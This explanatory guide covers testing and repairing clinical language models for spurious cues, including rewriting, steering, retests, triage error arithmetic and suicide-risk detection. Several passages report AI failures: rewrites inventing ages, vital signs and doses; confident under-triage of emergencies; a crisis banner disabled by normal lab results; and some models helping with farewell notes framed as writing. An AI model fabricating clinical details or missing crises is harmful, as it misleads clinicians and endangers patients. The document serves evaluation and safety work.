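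Rewriting takes two calls to the same model. In the first, the model turns the patient's account into a short case in medical language, with instructions to keep every symptom, number, medicine and denied complaint, to leave out money worries, emotions and metaphors, and to add nothing. In the second, it answers from the rewritten case alone. This halved the gap and raised accuracy on patients' voices by 3.9 points. For the shopkeeper with dementia, 8 of the 11 models gave the right diagnosis from the version full of metaphors, up from 2.

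Part of the improvement came simply from including the exam's original question in the second call, since many of the patients' versions had paraphrased it. In 207 cases where both patients' versions already contained the original question, rewriting narrowed the gap by 3.3 points, compared with 5.6 in the other cases.

Chain of thought with the instruction did as well for patients as rewriting did, at 58.7% against 58.6%. It left a wider gap between the patient's and clinician's versions because it also helped with the clinician's. If the aim is to give patients correct answers, these results don't favour rewriting, which also has a drawback that the other method avoids.

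The drawback is that models invent details when they rewrite patients' accounts. Of the rewrites, 34% stated a numeric age that the account did not give, typically about eight years off. Models added a vital sign, laboratory value or dose in 29% of rewrites of the version about money and 19% of rewrites of the version with metaphors. Rates of invention ranged from 5% to 39% across models. In a sample that an LLM judge checked, each medically relevant addition lowered the chance of a correct answer by about one percentage point.

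The rewrites also lost information. They kept 96% of the facts in the clinician's versions but only 81% to 84% of those in the patients', and this loss accounted for most of the remaining gap. Rewriting does not help if the model cannot follow the instructions. One medical model, OpenBioLLM, produced so few usable rewrites that its accuracy fell to 10%, and the researchers left it out of the averages. A clinic that uses rewriting should keep the patient's own words on screen and have software flag any number in the rewrite that is not in the original.

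### Steering individual answers

Developers who run an open model on their own computers can also correct its scores just before it answers. Sakib and colleagues did this in their 2026 study of 16 diseases with *Trajectory-Guided Steering*. It uses the logit lens to follow the model's leaning $m$ between "yes" and "no" through the layers, and it needs neither retraining nor a known cue. The procedure is as follows:

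1. Run the note through the model once without producing an answer, and record the leaning at every layer.
2. Find the layer where the uncertainty between "yes" and "no" first drops sharply, and take the leaning shortly before it as $m_{\text{early}}$. The leaning at the last layer is $m_{\text{final}}$.
3. Calculate a correction $e$ from the two.
4. Add $\alpha e$ to the score for "yes", subtract it from the score for "no", and let the model answer.

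The rule for the correction is

$$e=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the two leanings have opposite signs}\\ m_{\text{early}} & \text{if they agree and } |m_{\text{final}}|-|m_{\text{early}}|>\tau\\ -\max(m_{\text{early}},0) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If a leaning grows by more than $\tau$, the method pushes it further in the same direction. It pushes a "yes" that doesn't grow enough towards "no" and leaves everything else unchanged. The final leaning becomes $m_{\text{final}}+2\alpha e$.

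Suppose the early leaning is 1.2 and the final one is 1.0, with both $\alpha$ and $\tau$ set to 0.5, as in the main experiment. The leaning has not grown, so $e=-1.2$ and the new value is $1.0+2\times0.5\times(-1.2)=-0.2$, which changes the answer from "yes" to "no". If the final leaning were 3.0 instead, $e$ would be 1.2 and the new value would be 4.2, so the answer would stay "yes".

A push in the direction the model already favours cannot turn a "yes" into a "no", but it can turn "questionable", the third option in the prompt, into a "yes" or a "no". Many of the corrections presumably did this. Developers can check how much reading the layers helps by also forcing the uncorrected model to choose between "yes" and "no".

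The table compares the method with three prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, over roughly 17,000 answers.

| Method | Errors fixed | Correct answers broken | Net change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory-Guided Steering | 17.7% | 1.3% | +201 |
| Instruction to use clinical findings only | 12.9% | 2.8% | −126 |
| Instruction to be objective | 20.5% | 3.6% | −83 |
| Chain of thought | 35.7% | 47.5% | −6,206 |

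The two percentages have different bases, which makes them easy to misread. If a share $r$ of the original answers is wrong, a repair that fixes a share $f$ of the errors and breaks a share $b$ of the correct answers raises accuracy only when

$$r f>(1-r)\,b$$

The reported figures imply that about 13% of the original answers were wrong. At that rate, a prompt that fixes 20.5% of errors still lowers overall accuracy if it makes more than about 3% of the correct answers wrong, and the instruction to be objective did this to 3.6%. Steering raised accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points, while chain of thought lowered it by about 36 points.

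That collapse is surprising, because chain of thought was the best prompt in the same group's earlier tests on drug use and also helped with the retold exam cases. Formatting may explain part of it, since the scoring counted a reply without a recognisable answer as wrong. The earlier tests also used mostly larger models and reported only false positives. Developers should not assume that asking for reasoning makes a model more reliable.

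Steering made the answers less dependent on the gender word in the prompt, but much of the dependence remained. The share of answers that differed between "male" and "female" fell from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension and from 35.1% to 21.5% for diabetes, but it rose for two of the 16 diseases. Across all 16, it fell from 25.1% to 21.5%, which is no better than rewording the prompt alone. Combining steering with rewording lowered it to 16.1%.

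The method had a larger effect on another cue. In notes about drug use, removing the mentions of alcohol and smoking changed 31.7% of answers without the method and 16.8% with it. But on these notes a correction strength of 0.5 or less did more harm than good, so developers need their own labelled notes to choose the setting. All the models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and it is unclear whether the layers of larger models behave the same way.

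### Repairs that only appear to work

A repair can narrow the gap between groups while lowering accuracy for all of them. In Singh and colleagues' study, one method had the model fill in a fixed form with the patient's symptoms, test results and history, then answer from the form. It narrowed the gap almost exactly as much as rewriting did, but accuracy fell by 8.1 points for the clinician's voice and 3.2 points for the patients', partly because the form left out relevant facts such as home remedies.

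A repair can also remove real evidence. A prompt that rewrites text to leave out emotions and metaphors may be harmless for an exam question about a rash, but it would delete much of the evidence needed to screen for depression. A purely statistical search for cues could lead to the same mistake. In Ravuru and Srivastava's work on film reviews, the statistical filters flagged words such as "excellent" as suspicious, although a sentiment classifier ought to use them. Retraining on those words anyway left accuracy about the same.

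A repair may only move errors to another group. Among other methods, Ravuru and Srivastava tried training the main model together with a small model that sees only the cues, so that the main model learns what the cues cannot explain. The main model was better at recognising harmless comments about each of the eight identities when the cues came from UNMASK than when they came from counting single words, but it was worse at recognising toxic ones. In triage, a similar trade-off could mean fewer unnecessary visits but more missed emergencies.

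The model may also switch to a cue that nobody has tested. For instance, if a developer removes mentions of alcohol, the model may rely on mentions of smoking instead. Nguyen and colleagues' extra score shows how little it takes for a model to switch cues.

### Retests

The developer should run these tests on the repaired model and on the original, using the same texts:

1. **Repeat the edit that exposed the cue**, together with a paraphrase that changes a similar amount of text. Use texts that played no part in building or tuning the repair.
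2. **Count fixed and broken answers separately for each group**, and report each group's accuracy before and after. The gap alone is not enough.
3. **Test cases in which the feature is real evidence.** A model that now ignores alcohol should still find drug use in notes that record both, and a depression model should still respond to hopelessness.
4. **Test related cues**, such as smoking after a repair for alcohol. If the model is supposed to use only symptoms, set the symptom scores to zero. Its performance should collapse.
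5. **Retrain several times with different random seeds.** Three runs of one recipe in Shelat and colleagues' study had macro-F1 scores of 0.52, 0.60 and 0.61, a wider spread than the effect of most techniques they tested.
6. **Keep all of a writer's texts on one side of the split, and save a final test set for the chosen repair.** Shelat and colleagues estimate that picking the best of eight equally good candidates could inflate its apparent gain by up to 0.014 on their data.
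7. **Test the whole system as it will run.** Shelat and colleagues had set their decision thresholds using single models, but the finished system averaged five, which narrowed the range of the scores. Correcting the mismatch raised macro-F1 by 0.014, and none of their earlier comparisons had revealed it, because every system in them had the same fault.

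## Deciding whether the model may be used on patients

A repaired model can pass every retest and still be unsuitable for a particular job, because errors do more harm in some jobs than others. Wrongly recording drug use slightly distorts a research count, but misjudging chest pain can delay treatment. Before a hospital sets an acceptable error rate, it needs to know whom the errors would harm and whether anyone would notice them.

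| Use | Cue to test first | People whom errors harm | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting facts for research | Writing style, and related behaviour such as drinking | Groups whose notes cause more errors, through wrong research findings | Researchers can check a sample |
| Screening for depression | Talk of earlier diagnosis or therapy | People whose depression nobody has noticed | Clinicians assess people the model flags, but rarely the others |
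| Triaging patients' messages | Hesitant or calm wording | Urgent patients who play down their symptoms | Depends on whether staff still read unflagged messages |
| Detecting suicide risk in chat | Standard warning phrases, such as a stated plan | People who express the risk in another way | Usually none during the conversation |

### Eighteen more missed patients in 10,000 messages

Suppose a clinic receives 10,000 messages, of which 200 are urgent. A model flags 90% of the urgent ones (its *sensitivity*, or recall) and leaves 95% of the others unflagged (its *specificity*). Now suppose that hesitant wording causes the model to miss a tenth of the urgent messages it would otherwise have flagged.

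| | Without the wording effect | With the wording effect |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages found | 180 | 162 |
| Urgent messages missed | 20 | 38 |
| False alarms | 490 | 490 |
| Precision | 27% | 25% |
| Overall accuracy | 94.9% | 94.7% |

The number of missed patients nearly doubles, but overall accuracy falls by less than 0.2 percentage points. Accuracy is almost useless for this decision, since a model that flagged nothing would be 98% accurate.

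Overall sensitivity falls from 90% to 81%, but it is even lower for hesitant writers. If they make up 40 of the 200 urgent patients, the model finds only 18 of them (45%), compared with 144 of the other 160 (90%).

The clinic can lower the threshold for flagging a message, which catches more urgent patients at the price of more false alarms. If missing an urgent message is $k$ times as bad as a false alarm, the clinic should flag any message whose probability of being urgent is above

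$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

With $k=49$, the threshold is 2%. Choosing $k$ is a judgement for clinicians and patients. The formula assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate, but a shortcut can distort them. False alarms do further harm, because staff who see too many stop paying attention. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites studies in which clinicians overrode a large share of medication alerts.

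Precision also depends on how common depression is among the people screened. About 30% of the DAIC-WOZ participants count as depressed. A model with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% would have a precision of 63% among them, but only 31% in a clinic where 10% of patients are depressed. An interview can correct these false positives, but nobody has a reason to interview people the model classifies as not depressed, so a clinic should not treat a negative result as evidence of health. Before using the model, the clinic should know the model's sensitivity among clinically assessed people with no earlier diagnosis.

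### Decisions written as narrative

Research extraction is the easiest of the four uses to approve, because no patient's treatment depends on a single answer. The main danger is that the error rate differs between groups of notes. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Linguistic Blind Spots in Clinical Decision Extraction*, studied a model based on RoBERTa that searches discharge summaries for medical decisions, such as starting a drug or telling a patient when to call a doctor. They measured style by the share of very common words, such as "the", "if" and "you", which is lower in clinical shorthand than in full sentences.

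The model found 58% of the decisions written in the most telegraphic style and 24% of those in the most narrative style. The association with style remained after Elgaar and Amiri accounted for the type of decision. But they counted a decision as found only if the model marked exactly the same words as the annotators. When they accepted answers that overlapped with the annotators' words by at least half, overall recall rose from 48% to 71%, and the gap between styles shrank from 34 points to 12. Much of the gap therefore came from disagreement about where a decision starts and ends.

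The model's exact-match recall for advice to patients was 48%, the same as its overall recall. It did much worse on decisions about procedures (33%) and test results (28%). Elgaar and Amiri describe advice as a particular weakness because it is often narrative, but given these results, style is only part of the explanation.

Even a 12-point gap could produce a false research finding. If two hospitals each recorded 1,000 decisions, and the extractor found 750 at one and 630 at the other, a researcher would conclude that the second hospital made 16% fewer decisions. The extractor might also miss more decisions about women, which contained more pronouns and fewer proper nouns than decisions about men, although Elgaar and Amiri did not test this. Researchers can guard against such errors by checking a sample of notes from each group by hand and correcting the counts. Elgaar and Amiri studied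 one model and one collection, so the size of the gap will differ elsewhere.

### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service for health questions, in January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it with 60 written cases (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). Each case had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care such as lack of insurance, and whether someone close to the patient had commented on the symptoms. The service had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department.

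ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency in 33 of 64 answers (52%) about two emergencies, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The service made no such error in another 128 answers about four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction. Pooling all six conditions would give an error rate of 17%, so the 52% figure, which attracted wide attention, depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose.

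The comments from friends and family, such as a friend thinking the problem was nothing serious, are the closest thing in this test to a spurious cue. In borderline cases, the recommended urgency shifted in 32 of 240 answers with such a comment, compared with 8 of 240 without one. Nearly all the shifted answers stayed within the range that doctors considered acceptable, and comments had no significant effect in clear cases. Race and sex had no significant effect either, but the results do not rule out a difference of up to 14 percentage points between Black and White patients.

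Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) argue in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* that the test's format produced many of the errors. The prompt required the service to answer with a letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave each of five other models an asthma case 25 times with the lettered options and 25 times with a free reply. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 of 25 times when it had to choose a letter and all 25 times when it could reply freely. Two Gemini models showed the same pattern, while two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

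This is good evidence that a forced choice can make some models look worse than they are. It does not show that the format caused ChatGPT Health's errors, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not access that product. They also ran GPT-5.2 on 16 of the original asthma prompts, and it chose emergency care all 16 times. ChatGPT Health chose it only once on the same case in the same format, so the format cannot be the whole explanation. ChatGPT Health used a different model, GPT-5-mini, which may have been more sensitive to the format or worse at judging asthma.

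According to the trade publication DHInsights, OpenAI objected that people are meant to use the service over several turns. Ramaswamy's team replied that their cases were clearer and more complete than most patients' messages. Both points are reasonable, and only a test with multi-turn conversations can show which matters more.

### Missing facts and real users

In a conversation, the right response may be to ask a question. Hua and colleagues built 500 cases in which the patient's information arrives in up to three stages, and classified the models' replies at each stage as asking for information, suggesting self-care, recommending ordinary care or recommending urgent care. The best of 11 models had a macro-F1 of 0.50 without instructions and 0.63 when told to be brief, safe and clear about what to do. When the case called for a question, the instructed models asked one only 33.5% of the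 time and often recommended care too early. GPT-5.5 helped write the cases and classified the replies, so its biases may have influenced the scores.

Clinics sorting messages in a patient record system have less evidence to go on. In an early test, *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages*, ChatGPT gave the right priority to 140 of 150 invented messages to kidney specialists in each of two runs. But it handled 46 of the 50 emergencies correctly in the first run and 49 in the second, a difference that would matter to patients but didn't show up in the overall accuracy. Newer models still make such errors. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026), ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in 4 of 50 answers to high-risk questions about breathing problems, and Grok 4.1 did so in 11.

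These tests leave out the person who describes the problem and acts on the answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use one of three LLMs or any source they would normally use at home. Each participant received a written scenario, such as a sudden severe headache, and had to name possible conditions and choose a course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance.

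Working alone, the LLMs named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same LLMs named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and worse at naming a condition. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information. The LLMs also mentioned relevant conditions that participants then left out of their answers.

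Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The LLM told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The difference suggests extreme sensitivity to wording, but a single pair of conversations can't rule out random variation between runs.

Bean and colleagues collected the data in 2024 with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, so current models may help users more. Their warning against relying on simulated patients for testing still applies. When LLMs played the patients, they chose the right action 57% of the time, and their results only weakly predicted those of real people. A clinic should therefore test a patient-facing model with its own patients, using invented symptoms at first, before anyone relies on it.

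### Detecting suicide risk in chat

A consumer chatbot usually replies before any clinician sees the conversation, so nobody is there to correct a missed warning sign. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' test, ChatGPT Health showed a crisis line banner in all 16 versions of a case about a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. When the researchers added normal blood test results, the banner appeared in none of them, although the recommended urgency stayed the same. Normal blood results do not make suicide less likely, so a spurious cue had switched off a safeguard.

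The 16 versions all describe one patient, but the banner was unreliable in other cases too. It appeared for only 4 of 14 case descriptions, and it appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had.

Models can also rely too much on the standard signs of an emergency. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave chatbots 112 psychiatric cases. In 23 of 415 responses to emergencies (5.5%), the chatbots underestimated the urgency, each time recommending care within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. They often recognised that the person was deteriorating badly, but justified the lower level by citing the absence of active suicidal intent or violence. An auditor should add and remove statements that these signs are absent to see whether the answer changes.

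The chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23 of these errors. A hospital therefore could not catch them by sending only low-confidence answers to a clinician. The other 763 of the 786 wrong answers were too urgent. The task was also easier than a real chat, because the messages contained every relevant fact and had a median length of 564 words.

A model can recognise a crisis and still respond incompletely. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one specific step towards help that the clinicians had asked for. However, in a sample of 200 such conversations, 94.5% contained some route to a person who could help.

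A safety filter can also react to the wrong feature. One model in the study returned no text in 34.2% of conversations with an escalating pattern, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. The filter may be responding to agitation instead of danger, though the comparison does not show which words trigger it. A test that counts refusals as safe would have passed every empty response.

Newer models handle obvious crises better than older ones. In August 2026, Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model variants. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The newest models almost never encouraged suicide, but some still helped with a story or a farewell note when the details suggested that the user was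 at risk. Models therefore seem to respond less safely when the same distress is presented as a writing task, so a developer should test both direct expressions of distress and writing requests.

The hospital must test the product that patients will use. Transluce found that consumer apps were generally no safer than the versions sold to developers, apart from their banners with crisis resources. Companion apps, which are designed for friendship or romance, may be worse. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) reports an average of 15.1 warning signs per trial for these apps and 5.0 for general LLMs, as scored by an LLM judge.

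Even when a detector recognises danger, the system can also fail because the alert doesn't reach anyone. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026), testers discussed suicidal thoughts from more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, without triggering an alert. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes the findings and defends how it links accounts. Testing whether the whole system works requires sending messages from a teenager's account and checking that alerts reach the parent's phone.

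Moen (2026), in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, a page from the maker of a mental-health app, describes two US state laws that require a crisis protocol. A company could have such a protocol and still not know that including a normal blood test result turns it off. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that consumer health AI may need safety evaluation before sale, as medical devices do. A hospital should ask its regulator in writing which rules cover its intended use, and require edit tests and results by site in the contract even if the law does not.

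Given these failures, a service should use a detector only to add help. It can show a crisis line to everyone and use the detector to bring in a person sooner, but it should not use a low risk score to hide the crisis line or end a human check.

### When the alternative is an inconsistent clinician or no care

Refusing to deploy a model can also harm patients, because the existing service makes mistakes too. Two clinicians rating the same case from Weilnhammer and colleagues' study chose the same level of urgency only 63% of the time. For many patients, no clinician is available. According to OpenAI figures reported by DHInsights, about 70% of conversations with ChatGPT Health take place outside clinic hours, and more than 580,000 messages a week come from places over 30 minutes from a hospital.

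Disagreement among clinicians is weaker support for deploying the model than it first appears. In 110 of the 112 cases, they either largely agreed on one level of urgency or split between two neighbouring ones. Disagreeing over whether a patient needs care today or tomorrow is less serious than missing an emergency.

One model's errors are also harder to catch than those of several people. If two nurses each miss 20% of urgent messages independently, both will miss a given urgent message only 4% of the time. Asking one model twice offers much less protection if hesitant wording causes the mistake, because the model reads the same wording both times. Real nurses also tend to miss some of the same messages, but physicians' advice changed less than most models' when only the tone changed.

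For patients without access to care, a model is fairly compared with what they would otherwise do. Bean and colleagues' control group mostly used search engines and trusted health websites, and chose the right action about as often as people using an LLM. A hospital that offers a chatbot because patients lack care should show that its own patients make better decisions with it. Ranji argues in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that performance in real triage is the decisive test, and that human clinicians still do better there.

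The argument for deployment is much stronger when the model only changes the order in which staff read messages. Suppose the invented clinic has a backlog of 10,000 messages and reads 1,000 a day. In random order, an urgent patient waits five days on average. If staff read the model's 652 flagged messages first, the 162 urgent patients among them wait about 0.3 days on average. The 38 it missed wait about 5.3 days, roughly eight hours longer than in random order. If the clinic instead uses the model as a filter and never reads unflagged messages, those 38 patients get no reply.

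A clinic could reasonably accept the model for sorting messages but not for filtering them, even though its error rate is the same in both uses. Sorting still puts hesitant writers at the back of the queue, and it can turn into filtering if staff run out of time before they reach the end. The clinic should set a maximum waiting time for unflagged messages and check that staff keep to it.

### Monitoring after release

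A model that was acceptable at launch may not stay acceptable, because suppliers change their models, hospitals change their templates, and patients learn new ways to phrase their requests. An update can also make a model more accurate but more likely to miss emergencies. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, a newer version of Gemini Pro was 25 percentage points more accurate than an older one, but its sensitivity to emergencies was 3.6 points lower. The drop in sensitivity amounts to one case out of 28, which is too few to show a real decline, but it illustrates why a hospital should track accuracy and sensitivity separately.

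Randomly checking unflagged messages is a slow way to discover a wording effect. In the invented clinic, the share of unflagged messages that are urgent rises from 0.21% to 0.41%. A sample of 500 would contain about one urgent message before the change and about two after it, too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

Repeating an edit test is far more sensitive. The clinic could keep 200 messages that clinicians have judged urgent, with a hesitant rewrite and a matched paraphrase of each. Suppose the model labels 180 of the originals and 162 of the hesitant rewrites as urgent, and never misses an original when it labels the hesitant rewrite urgent. McNemar's test then gives a p-value below 0.0001.

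The test set should cover several ways of communicating. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) provides an example, with simulated users who each have one of four levels of suicide risk and disclose it to a low, moderate or high degree. Keeping the risk level fixed while varying the disclosure would show whether a chatbot misses the risk in people who are less direct.

The hospital also needs error rates from real use, broken down by site and writing style. Elgaar and Amiri suggest the share of common words as a simple indicator of style, and software can calculate it for every note. Staff can then check more notes written in styles where the model has done badly. For triage, they can also look for unflagged patients who went to an emergency department within a few days. This finds serious misses faster than random checks, but overlooks patients who went elsewhere or stayed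 at home.

The hospital should decide before launch which results would make it stop using the model, because a team that has come to depend on the model will find reasons to keep it.

| Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model, or the hospital changes the prompt | Keep the old version or return to manual work until the new one passes the edit tests |
| Hesitant rewrites hide more urgent messages than the agreed limit | Stop using the model for triage |
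| Sensitivity at one site or for one writing style falls below the agreed limit | Withdraw the model there and look for the cue |
| A patient comes to harm after the model left a message unflagged | Rerun the message with edits, and have staff read similar unflagged messages |
| Staff dismiss most alerts without reading them | Suspend the model, because the human check has stopped working |

If the hospital rents the model, it should also ask the supplier how long the tested version will stay available. Weilnhammer and colleagues could not repeat six of their trials a few months later because the service they used no longer offered the two Grok models they had tested. A clinic that lost its model this way would need enough trained staff to read its messages without one while it tested a replacement.
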